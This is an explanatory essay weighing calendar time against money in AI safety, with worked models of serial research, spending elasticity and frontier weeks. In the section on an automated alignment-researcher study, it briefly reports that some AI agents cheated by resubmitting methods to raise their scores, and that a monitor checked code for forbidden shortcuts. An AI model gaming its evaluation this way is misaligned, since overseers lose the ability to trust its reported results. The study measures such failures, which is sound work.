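# Valuing Delay in AI Development: Serial Time Against Money

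## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing great harm, needs money and calendar time, and both are scarce. Money pays for researchers, experiments and computers. Calendar time is the months left before anyone builds systems capable of a catastrophe, such as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Gaining one often means giving up some of the other. A new AI company may earn billions that its founders could spend on safety, while its products and discoveries bring dangerous systems closer. A developer that stops work on its next model for a month may delay those systems but loses sales. Valuing delay means estimating how much money that time is worth, so that people facing such a choice can judge whether the trade is a good one.

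### A $10 billion question

In early December 2022, an undergraduate using the name Joshc published a post called *You should consider launching an AI startup* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He argued that AI companies could earn a great deal as the technology improved, that his readers had seen this coming before most people, and that AI safety needed the money. He guessed that another $10 billion AI company was unlikely to bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) by more than a few weeks, and he thought the money was worth losing that time. He later retracted the post.

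The comments are more useful than the post because in them Joshc framed the dispute as an exchange rate between money and time. He conceded that AI startups would speed up progress somewhat. The remaining questions were how much expected money a founder would be trading for how much expected time, and what each of these "two currencies" was worth in terms of the other. He asked one critic whether they would trade $10 billion for three weeks.

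"Definitely not!" the critic replied, refusing the $10 billion in order to keep the three weeks. The answer alone is ambiguous, since trading $10 billion for three weeks could also mean paying the money to gain the weeks. But the critic went on to say that alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, lacked talent and time but not funding, and that it was hard to think of anything to buy that would be worth $10 billion. Those are reasons to turn money down. Joshc meant his question the same way, since he listed a belief that money would be less useful than he expected among the possible reasons for refusing.

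The critic also tentatively suggested that it might be worth giving up one day for $10 billion, but probably not two days for $20 billion. In Joshc's question, a week was worth about $3.3 billion. The critic's price for one day is equivalent to $70 billion a week, 21 times as much. Since the rate is the same for both days, the critic must have thought either that a second $10 billion would do less good than the first or that losing a second day would do more harm.

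They also disagreed about the number of weeks. The critic thought a successful startup had a large chance of speeding up AGI a little and a small chance of speeding it up a lot, perhaps by months or years. A founder who considers only the likely case will miss most of the expected loss. For example, with a 90 per cent chance of losing one week and a 10 per cent chance of losing thirty, the expected loss is 3.9 weeks, three of which come from the unlikely case.

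The critic was describing funding at a particular time. A later post, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, reports that the Long-Term Future Fund, which had funded the author's own research, no longer had enough money for all the grants it wanted to make. The author could not tell whether the shortage would last, since researchers might have moved into the field faster than donors had. If it did last, earning money to give away might again be a useful career for people worried about alignment. The shortage is evidence against a flat claim that the field has all the money it needs, but it bears much less on the $10 billion question. A shortage at a fund that makes modest grants shows that the next few million dollars would do good, but not how much good the ten-billionth dollar would do.

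### Serial time, parallel work and frontier weeks

Both sides of the exchange relied on a distinction between work that more money can speed up and work that it can't. When building a house, for example, the foundation has to harden for, say, 28 days before the walls go up, and no amount of money shortens the wait. Painting the rooms might take one painter ten days, or ten painters one day. The two jobs together take 38 days with one painter, 29 with ten, and still slightly more than 28 with a thousand.

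Serial time is calendar time available for work whose steps must happen in order, like waiting for concrete to set. Parallel work is work that more people, AI copies or computers can finish sooner, like painting. Money buys parallel work fairly directly, and Joshc treated money and parallel work as interchangeable. He agreed with the critic that serial time was more valuable, but doubted that it was astronomically more valuable. The size of the gap depends on how much of safety research must be done in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that an important part of it must be.

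The frontier is the most capable AI systems that exist at a given date, whoever built them. A frontier week is a shift of one week in the date at which the frontier reaches a given capability. Suppose several builders on one street are racing to finish the first house. The street's frontier is the house furthest along, and if the first roof goes on a week earlier than it otherwise would have, the frontier has moved by one week. The builder in third place can gain a month without changing the date of the first roof.

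That last point favours startups. A company that releases its own product six months early may not remove any frontier weeks, because the leading developers were already ahead of it. It does remove some if the leaders copy its methods, or if its success draws more investment into the industry. The critic described another way a company could remove them. A company that trains no models can still work out how to get more from existing language models, and can build software that such models find easy to operate. A weaker model with better tools may then do what would otherwise have required a stronger one. Frontier weeks are defined by what systems can do, so this kind of advance counts even if nobody has trained a better model.

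The distinction also means there is a limit to what one developer can achieve by slowing down. Suppose the leader would reach some dangerous capability on 1 March and its closest rival on 15 March. If the leader pauses for four weeks, the rival gets there first, on 15 March. The world gains only two frontier weeks from the leader's four-week pause, and it would gain only two days if the rival were two days behind.

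### Selling time and buying time

A party in this market sells time when it takes money and the frontier moves faster as a result, and buys time when it gives up money to slow the frontier.

Founders are the clearest example of people who sell time for money, and Joshc was advising people to become founders. But a founder can also give up money to buy time. In *retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup*, a founder with strong moral objections to advancing AI capabilities describes keeping his company as quiet as he could, which made it much harder to raise funds and find customers. Nobody can say how many weeks a small team's secrecy delayed frontier AI, and it may well have been none.

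Investors who put capital into an AI company trade time for money, even if they plan to give away the profits, because the company spends the capital to speed up development years before it makes any profit. Donors face the same trade-off when they decide whether to keep shares in AI developers to fund later grants, or whether to pay for work that might slow frontier development. Governments accept faster development in return for jobs and tax revenue when they court AI investment. When they impose a slowdown, they gain time but give up growth their citizens would otherwise have had.

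Developers do both on the largest scale. In January 2023 OpenAI took an investment from Microsoft that *who aligns the alignment researchers* puts at $10 billion. The same post describes two views of such laboratories. The kinder view is that they have kept their original mission but watered it down to make room for profit, and the harsher is that they do more harm than good because they hasten AGI. Microsoft's investment matches the sum in Joshc's question, but the bargains are very different. A developer already at the frontier can spend new money on advancing it, so each dollar plausibly shortens the time to AGI more than a dollar earned by a company selling applications, and a smaller part of it is likely to reach safety work.

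A developer buys time by holding back a model or pausing its training, and it loses revenue as a result. That lost revenue can overstate the loss to safety work. If the developer would have spent nine-tenths of it on chips, salaries and dividends, safety work loses only the remaining tenth. The shareholders still lose all of it, so a pause can cost the company much more than it costs the world. Founders who sell time can be tempted to do so even when it is a bad trade for the world, because they keep much of the money while everyone shares the risk.

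### From dollars to risk

Dollars and weeks have no common unit, so a comparison has to convert both into something else. The natural choice is the probability of catastrophe, measured in percentage points of risk, where one point is a change of 0.01 in that probability. Four steps lead there. The first estimates how many frontier weeks a sum of money costs, and the next how much risk each lost week adds. Then comes the amount of risk that the same money removes once somebody spends it on safety work. The last step sets the risk removed against the risk added. In symbols, for a party deciding whether to sell time:

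M → w = a·M → risk added = r·w;  M → risk removed = b·s·M;  accept if b·s·M > r·w

Here M is the sum in billions of dollars, w is the number of frontier weeks lost, and a is the number of weeks lost per billion. Each lost week adds r percentage points of risk. A share s of the money reaches safety work, and each billion spent there removes b percentage points of risk. For a party buying time, w is the number of weeks gained and the test is reversed, so the party should give up the money if r·w is greater than b·s·M. Earlier AI would also bring its benefits earlier, so a full account has to count those benefits in favor of selling time and their delay against buying it.

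To apply the test to an invented example, suppose a founder builds a company worth $10 billion. That is the value of the whole company, not the founder's cash, a distinction the forum exchange overlooked. If the founder owns a fifth of the company and gives it all to safety work, s is 0.2 and safety work receives $2 billion. Each billion removes 0.05 percentage points of risk, so the gift removes 0.1 points. If the company takes away three frontier weeks, and each lost week adds 0.02 points, the added risk is 0.06 points and the founder should go ahead. If it takes away nine weeks, the added risk is 0.18 points and the founder should not.

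If every quantity in the formula were a fixed rate, M would cancel out. The decision would then depend only on whether b·s exceeds r·a, and the company's size would make no difference. The critic's answer about the second day is a reason to doubt that the rates are fixed. If each additional billion does less good than the last, b falls as M grows, and a trade that is worth making at $100 million can be a bad one at $10 billion.

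In the founder's case, the risk removed is 1.7 times the risk added. Because the steps are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. If each of the four uncertain numbers (b, s, r and w) is wrong by a factor of three, and all four errors push the same way, the result is wrong by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81. Independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so if each number could easily be wrong by a factor of three, the typical combined error is a factor of nine. The true ratio could then easily lie anywhere from about 0.2 to 15. The founder should stay out if it is below 1, so the calculation is not yet precise enough to decide the matter.

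The two people on the forum disagreed by even more than this. If the critic's "months or years" is read as six months, or 26 weeks, it is nearly nine times Joshc's three weeks. The critic also valued each week at 21 times the price in Joshc's question, so the two differences multiply to a factor of about 180. At $10 billion a day, the critic would have wanted about $1.8 trillion for those six months, compared with the $10 billion on offer.

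The errors are also unlikely to be independent. The critic pointed out that if the startup makes $10 billion, it will also have had an unusual influence on the technology, so a high M tends to come with a high w. The critic also expected investors and staff to press a successful company to become another AGI developer. If they succeeded, w would rise and s would fall together, and an estimate that averaged each separately would make the bargain look better than it is.

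The calculation should also include companies that fail. Joshc imagined many people trying to earn money for safety, of whom a few might succeed, but his guess of a few weeks was for a company that had already succeeded. In November 2021, the founder in *retrospective lessons from the failed alignment startup* gave his own venture a 20 per cent chance of success. At those odds, five founders who take the advice produce one success on average. Suppose that success is worth $10 billion and loses three frontier weeks, and each of the four failures loses half a week through the methods it spreads and the investment it attracts. The total loss for the $10 billion is then five frontier weeks instead of three.

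## Which safety research needs time and which can be bought

A lost frontier week does more harm when more of safety research is serial, because money can make up only for lost parallel work. Nate Soares built a toy model to show how much a field can lose from a trade when it ignores this difference.

### A field with 1,000 person-years of work

Suppose that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into independent chunks that take one person five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. Soares thought it more realistic that 1,800 people would work for ten years, with only a tenth of them doing the job correctly, and only half the time, which also comes to 900 useful person-years. The other 100 person-years form four chunks of 25 years each. Four people can work on them at once, but nobody can finish any chunk in less than 25 years.

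If AGI is 26 years off and everyone starts today, 184 people can finish the research with a year to spare. Suppose someone offers to supply all 900 years of parallel work immediately, on condition that AGI arrives two years sooner. The field would then have nine-tenths of its research done, but only 24 years to finish the four long chunks, which each take 25. In the model, unfinished alignment means catastrophe, so accepting the offer is fatal. The offer also gains the field little, since 180 people would have finished the parallel work by year five anyway.

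Soares used the model to answer researchers who advance AI capabilities (what AI systems can do) and defend this by saying that their work advances alignment even more. Gaining two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress can still leave the field worse off if the alignment progress is parallel work and the capabilities progress uses up serial time, which the field can't replace.

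The result depends heavily on AGI being 26 years away. Losing two years would make no difference if AGI were 40 years away, because the field would still have enough time, or if it were 20 years away, because the field would fail anyway. But nobody knows the date, so each lost week adds a similar amount of risk. If AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time from 10 to 40 years from now, the field has a 50 per cent chance of getting the 25 years it needs. Moving every possible date two years earlier lowers that chance by 2/30, or 6.7 percentage points, which is about 0.064 points for each lost week. At that rate, the founder whose $10 billion company took away three frontier weeks would add 0.19 points of risk while removing 0.1, and should stay out.

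The model assumes that all four long chunks are necessary, and that 24 years of progress on a 25-year chunk is worth nothing. It also assumes that helpers, better tools and results from the parallel work can't shorten a chunk, although experiments might well show a theorist which ideas to drop. And it assumes that somebody is already working on each chunk. If nobody has started on one, hiring a researcher today means it will be finished earlier, by as long as the post would otherwise have stayed empty, so money can sometimes buy serial progress. The model also leaves out research done by AI systems.

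Soares said his real view was more complicated than the model, but he thought 25 years was optimistic for work that needs new concepts. His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thought both would have been hard to achieve without one person spending years rethinking the foundations. He also thought that scientific fields often grow up around slightly wrong ideas, which a new generation has to master before it can replace them. If a field needs three such rounds, they won't fit into five years, however many people it hires. He put the study of how existing AI systems behave at the other extreme, because many people can make observations at the same time. He placed much of today's alignment research somewhere in between.

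These examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering has often moved much faster in wartime, when governments assigned far more people to it. But engineers need a problem that is already specified. People who share Soares's view think nobody has yet specified the alignment problem, though they accept that a great deal of engineering could be done in parallel once somebody has.

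### What doubling the researchers buys

Computer designers met the same problem when they tried to speed up programs by adding processors. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the result. Let f be the share of a project's time that goes into steps nobody can divide, and let N be the factor by which the workforce grows:

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

As N grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/f. A project with a serial share of 10 per cent can never go more than ten times as fast. In Soares's model, one person would need 1,000 years and an unlimited workforce would still need 25, so the largest possible speed-up is 40 and f is 2.5 per cent. Soares counted 10 per cent of the labour as serial, but f is lower because the four long chunks can run side by side, and only the longest chain of steps limits the speed-up.

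Growth economists usually describe the problem differently, making research output proportional to L^λ, where L is the amount of research labour and λ is a number below one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a growth model of AI research, raises research labour to a power in this way. The gap between λ and one is the parallelisation penalty. It reflects that extra researchers may duplicate one another's efforts or have trouble dividing up the most valuable work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, list these problems among the reasons that a larger research workforce brings diminishing returns.

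The table applies both formulas to invented values.

| Assumption | Speed-up from twice the researchers | Ten-year programme then takes | Speed-up from 100 times the researchers | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial share of 10% | 1.82 | 5.5 years | 9.2 | 10 |
| Serial share of 50% | 1.33 | 7.5 years | 1.98 | 2 |
| λ = 0.75 | 1.68 | 5.9 years | 32 | none |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.41 | 7.1 years | 10 | none |

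The two formulas give similar answers when a field doubles in size but very different answers when it grows a hundredfold. The history of a field that has only ever doubled is little help in telling which formula it follows. A donor deciding whether to fund a few more researchers can use either one, but someone planning to spend billions needs to know whether there is a ceiling.

Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that there must be a limit to how much adding researchers can speed up research. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. He proposes that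 effective research input is whichever is smaller, the raw supply of researchers and equipment or the level of "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. Once the raw supply exceeds the level of parallelization technology, further hiring adds nothing until that technology improves, and improving it also takes research.

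Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited progress more than a lack of serial time. If the same is true of alignment, money still buys progress at the field's current size.

### Whether alignment researchers use one another's results

The penalty is small when researchers can pick up where others left off. If each follows their own approach and nobody uses the results, a thousand researchers make a thousand separate attempts. More money then pays for more attempts, which raises the chance that one succeeds but doesn't make any of them faster. Soares has argued that alignment researchers are in roughly this position and that their efforts don't seem to build on one another.

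The available measurements bear only indirectly on which safety research needs time and which can be bought. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, and a handful of authors and papers accounted for most of the links between the two. This shows a gap between the two fields, but researchers within AI safety could still be working together closely.

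Two people who both work on "alignment" may not produce results that fit together, either. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the word covers several distinct aims, such as preventing AI systems from taking over and getting them to behave with good social judgement. A result that helps with the first may be no use to someone working on the second.

A small pilot in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) is more relevant. It examined ten alignment papers and found independent verification in none of them. The sample is tiny, but even at the upper confidence limit of 27.8 per cent, the practice would be uncommon. A researcher who builds on unchecked results may discover years later that an early step was wrong, and then has to repeat the steps after it. Money can buy checking now, which protects later serial work. None of these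 studies gives a value for λ.

### Speeding up safety and capabilities together

Contrary to Soares, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, holds that speeding up safety and capabilities together changes little. In Soares's example, suppose something brings AGI forward from 26 years away to 24. If it speeds up alignment research in the same proportion, the 25-year chunks of safety research take 23.1 years, and safety still finishes first. Soares assumes the chunks still take 25 years, so safety finishes too late. The outcome depends on how much of the speed-up carries over to the longest chain of safety research. With these numbers, half is enough, because the chunks need to shrink by only one year when the AGI date moves by two.

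Some safety research may be easier to do later. More capable systems give researchers something more realistic to study, and more people and money will probably arrive once the danger looks close. Some theoretical work may also have to wait, because nobody yet knows what kind of system the theory has to describe. In that case, extra years at the start would help less than Soares's model implies. Soares considered the argument about people and money, and replied that the last stage before AGI might well contain many more researcher-years but still few calendar years. The extra researchers would therefore help only if the remaining work could be done in parallel.

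Capability research may also involve long chains of steps that must be done in order. If building AGI took 26 years of such steps, adding people to the parallel work wouldn't change the date, and a startup that contributed only parallel work would remove no frontier weeks. Soares's argument depends on capability research being easier to speed up than safety research. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much slow steps hold back AI development. The most important slow step appears to be training, since a single run can take three months or more, though developers may avoid this delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for safety research.

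There are no measurements to go by, but Christiano's view is most plausible for experimental safety work, which uses the same models and computers as capability research and speeds up as they get faster. It is least plausible for theory developed by a few people whose pace doesn't depend on the chips they have, though that could change if AI systems start doing the theory.

### More copies, faster thinking and waiting for experiments

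AI systems can add research labour by running many copies or by thinking faster than people do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a separate measure for each in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. A company's serial labour acceleration is four if its AI tools are exactly as useful to it as having no AI but employees who did everything four times as fast. Its parallel labour acceleration is four if the tools are exactly as useful as having no AI but four times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and knowledge. Redwood regards parallel acceleration as much less useful than the same amount of serial acceleration.

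The distinction matters when a developer reports a single figure. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Claude Mythos Preview model without making clear what kind of gain it meant. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the serial acceleration was about 1.55 times. It estimated that a fourfold serial acceleration would make overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because progress also depends on compute. A reader of Redwood Research's post pointed out that both measures have a weakness, because AI changes the work people choose to do. Even very fast employees wouldn't write by hand all the code that a company with AI tools produces.

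The gain also depends on which tasks AI speeds up. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, modelled a researcher whose coding gets faster while nothing else does. In the simplest version, if AI multiplies the amount of code by some factor, research output is multiplied by that factor raised to the power β, where β is the share of time spent on coding. If coding takes 30 per cent of the time and AI multiplies the amount of code by ten, output doubles, since 10^0.3 is about 2. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of only 1.37 for the same figures, because it leaves out the possibility that researchers make up for a shortage of other work by writing more code, for example by running an extra experiment instead of thinking harder about which one to run.

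A thousand copies working at human speed would not shorten one of Soares's 25-year chunks if its steps really do have to follow one another. A system that thinks four times as fast would finish the chunk in 6.25 years. If five of the 25 years are spent waiting for experiments, though, that system would take 5 + 20/4 = 10 years. With the same five-year wait, the chunk would take 5.7 years at 30 times human speed and 5.2 years at 120 times, because almost all the remaining time is waiting.

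The figures of 30 and 120 come from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which considers what might happen if AI systems rapidly improved their own software. In one illustration, 30,000 AI researchers thinking at 30 times human speed become 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Their number grows a thousandfold and their speed only fourfold, so most of the new labour is parallel. The systems also become more capable, which could shorten a serial chunk in a way that neither copying nor speed does, since a better researcher makes fewer false starts.

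Trammell finds similar limits in AI research. More compute lets a developer run more experiments in parallel, but each experiment includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones. Copies of an AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know, and all of them can share code and records instantly. He therefore expects that far more copies than people could usefully work together, though not an unlimited number. Today's copies also tend to share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

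Trammell describes three cases for AI development. If methods of working in parallel improve at least as quickly as the supply of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as standard models predict. If they improve somewhat more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. The second and third cases would help safety, since they would add frontier weeks without anyone spending money to get them. Trammell says researchers have barely studied which case applies, and suggests giving the same problem to increasingly large teams of AI agents and measuring how much faster the larger teams make progress.

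### The automated alignment researcher study

Nobody has run quite that experiment on safety research, but an Anthropic study from August 2026 shows how much of one kind of safety work AI agents can already do. It builds on *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), which reported that agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. The August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), extended the approach to ten faults that published tests can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (obeying a harmful request because the user has disguised it).

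For each fault, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A second AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then used the method to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The score measured how much the method closed the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour across three to five tests. A method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's result on every test, and the program rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The agents posted their results and code on a shared forum so they could build on one another's work.

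For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that the team then tried on models up to 4.7 times as large still worked. Twenty-eight human safety researchers spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas in total for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, and each of the agents' figures is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

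Each agent also used only about $4 of AI model time an hour, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips for training, while a single researcher's eight hours would cost $1,200. In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 per cent on alignment, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training, though the score covered only the same ten faults.

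The study also tested, on a small scale, whether the agents gained from one another's results. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell by about a quarter, from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. They ran each version only once, so the true effect could be quite different. As Trammell would expect, the agents' methods were also similar, with 98 per cent of those on sycophancy using the same basic approach. This doesn't seem to have hurt their results, since runs that explored a wider range of ideas did no better.

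Safety work of this kind is therefore cheap to buy, provided somebody has already built a good test. Anthropic's blog gave the study a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper more accurately describes the failures as "well-characterized". Agents can't work this way on a fault that nobody knows how to measure, and where people have to judge the results, the agents' mistakes may go unnoticed. Two of the AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected a similar bottleneck in AI research, with good ideas harder to identify than to produce. Automated labour may help to build the missing tests. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that AI systems could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving the methods people use to evaluate AI. But those systems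 would need checking as well. In Chen and colleagues' study, 2.4 per cent of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance.

Some experiments will also take much longer. Chen and colleagues expect that some of the harder faults will appear only when an AI system has been working for days, and that researchers will need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. With half-hour training runs, five agents can test about 150 methods in two days, in about 30 rounds each. If each round took a month, 30 rounds would take two and a half years. A developer with enough money could have 150 agents test all 150 methods in the first month, but none of those tests could build on the results of the others.

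## How many weeks money buys an AI developer

Money has the same limits in capability research as in safety research. A developer can use it to reach a milestone sooner only by buying more chips and hiring more people, and doubling both doesn't double the developer's speed. The number of weeks gained depends on how much of the money goes to research and how much that spending speeds research up.

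### Following the money into research

A company valued at $10 billion doesn't have $10 billion to spend, because its valuation comes from the price investors last paid for its shares, which reflects the profits they hope for in later years. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was about $4.5 billion, according to late-year projections that Epoch AI took from press reports. *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, gave the company's valuation in April 2026 as $380 billion, 84 times that revenue. The multiple was partly due to how fast revenue was growing.

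A developer's research spending also differs from its revenue. Anthropic's expenses in 2025 were about $9.7 billion, more than twice its revenue, and included $4.1 billion for training models. Investors made up the difference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that leading AI companies generally rely more on investors' expectations than on current sales to fund their work. A successful product may therefore add more to a developer's research budget by impressing investors than by earning money.

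The startups in Joshc's argument would mostly have sold applications, which usually run on another company's models. Suppose such a startup is worth $10 billion, has revenue of $500 million a year, and pays $200 million of that to the developer whose models it uses. If the developer puts 42 per cent of its money into training, as Anthropic did in 2025, $84 million a year goes to research, which is less than 1 per cent of the startup's valuation.

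The developer still has to turn the money into chips and staff, and it may not find enough of either. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, and that the problem was the ban on shipping it advanced chips. Developers elsewhere may lack buildings and power. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, *GATE* (2025), represents these obstacles as adjustment costs, an extra charge for expanding capacity quickly.

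When supply can't expand, buyers with more money bid up the price. Cunningham and colleagues therefore measure growth in research effort as growth in spending minus growth in input prices. If a developer spends a third more but input prices rise 10 per cent, it gets only 21 per cent more research inputs.

### From spending to weeks

Suppose a developer is T weeks from some milestone at its present pace. It spends M a year on research and now adds ΔM a year. Let ε be the elasticity of research speed, the percentage by which research speeds up when spending grows by one per cent. The larger budget multiplies research speed by (1 + ΔM/M)^ε and divides the remaining time by the same factor, so

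weeks saved = T × [1 − (1 + ΔM/M)^(−ε)]

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is an economic model of how a regulator might pace AI development, and it relates research speed to compute in the same way. Gan assumes an ε of 0.5 rather than estimating it from data. At that value, a developer needs four times the compute to double its speed.

Suppose a developer spends $30 billion a year on research and is a year from the milestone. An extra $10 billion raises its spending by a third. If ε is 0.5, its research goes 1.155 times as fast and it reaches the milestone 7.0 weeks early. If ε is 0.25, it gets there 3.6 weeks early. The $84 million from the application startup would save about half a day if ε is 0.5. A research budget of $30 billion is plausible for the largest developers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI committed to spending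 about $50 billion on compute in 2026, though some of that compute serves customers.

Both answers assume that the developer's budget would otherwise have stayed level for the year. If its research inputs would have doubled every six months anyway, as compute does in Gan's scenario, a third more inputs throughout the year saves 5.2 weeks at the higher elasticity and 3.1 at the lower. The saving is smaller because the weeks saved come off the end of the year, when the developer would have been making the fastest progress. A 10 per cent rise in prices would also reduce the gain, from 7.0 weeks to 4.8 in the original example.

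The result changes far more if the $10 billion joins a larger pool. The technology site Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a total of about $725 billion that year. If M is $725 billion and ε is 0.5, an extra $10 billion saves 2.5 days. Amazon and Alphabet have since raised their plans, according to Fortune and SiliconANGLE, but even a total of $800 billion would only reduce the saving to 2.3 days.

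At a budget of $30 billion a year, the $10 billion pays for about 17 weeks of research. If ε is 0.5, each extra week's worth of spending saves at most half a week, so the total saving is at most 8.7 weeks, and diminishing returns reduce that to 7.0. At $725 billion a year, the same money pays for only five days of research and saves at most two and a half. The saving is smaller because the budget is 24 times as large, not because the developer has become worse at using money.

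Neither budget is quite right. Using $30 billion means assuming that the date of the milestone depends on one developer's own research and that it learns nothing from others. Using $725 billion treats everything the four firms build as one shared research programme, but much of that investment pays for data centres that serve cloud customers, search and advertising, and the figure excludes researchers' salaries. If a quarter of the $725 billion went to research that all the leading developers could use, an extra $10 billion would save nearly ten days. For a single developer close to the frontier, $30 billion seems the better starting point, because leading developers keep many of their methods secret and can't use one another's chips without paying for them.

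### How strongly research responds to money

Nobody has measured ε directly at a leading developer, so forecasters have had to choose values for their models, and economists have tried to infer ε from spending and past progress.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate AI research, cautions that only some of the parameters in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. By default, the model raises compute for experiments to the power 0.65 and coding labour to the power 0.5, then combines the two so that a shortage of one limits the value of the other. ε lies between 0.5 and 0.65 if a developer expands both in proportion, and is lower if it can expand only one. The group expects a shortage of compute for experiments to make further automation of coding less and less useful.

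A simpler version of that model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives a stronger response. Its exponents on labour and compute add up to between 0.8 and 1, so a third more of both would save 10.7 to 13 weeks. Labour accounts for 12 to 35 per cent of that sum, which leaves an exponent of 0.52 to 0.88 for compute. METR describes these inputs as basically educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

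The longest historical record suggests a smaller benefit from compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with an exponent of 0.2 on compute and 0.8 on labour. At those values, a developer that bought a third more chips and hired nobody would save only 2.9 weeks. The fit includes decades when researchers had very little computing power, and it depends on a rough estimate of how much of the world's computing went to AI. Extra chips may affect progress quite differently at a laboratory that runs thousands of costly experiments.

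The two sets of exponents give nearly the same result when labour and compute grow by the same factor, because each set adds up to about 1. They give different results when only one input can grow, as is usual for a developer with a lot of new money and few qualified people to hire.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well compute and research labour can replace each other. Its main model indicates that they are strong substitutes, so a developer short of chips could compensate with more or better researchers. When the model is adjusted because frontier experiments need ever more compute, the same data indicate that the two are strong complements, meaning that one can hardly replace the other. Which result holds depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can't, hiring more staff without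 adding chips would save hardly any time.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to use a developer's accounts to estimate how much research effort responds to each input. If a developer gets its research at the lowest possible cost, the last dollar it spends on chips yields as much as the last dollar it spends on staff. The elasticity of research effort to each input then equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute is the other two-thirds, a third more compute with the same staff raises research effort by 21 per cent, since (4/3)^(2/3) is 1.21. With speed rising as the square root of effort, the developer saves 4.8 weeks, compared with 7.0 if it could also expand its staff by a third. If the developer misjudges what its inputs are worth, the spending shares reflect its beliefs rather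 than the true elasticities.

They also estimate the return to research, which relates long-run growth in software efficiency to long-run growth in research effort. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year to train a model of the same quality. The staff and chips behind that progress have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The return differs from ε because improvements get harder to find over the long run, and multiplying it by the rate at which they get harder gives ε. METR's guess for that rate is between 0.3 and 1, where 1 means that after efficiency doubles, the same effort produces percentage gains at half the speed. The implied ε is also between 0.3 and 1.

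| Source of the value | What grows by a third | ε | Weeks saved out of 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, assumed | Compute | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| AI Futures Project, partly guessed | Compute and labour | 0.5–0.65 | 7.0–8.9 |
| METR, guessed | Compute and labour | 0.8–1 | 10.7–13.0 |
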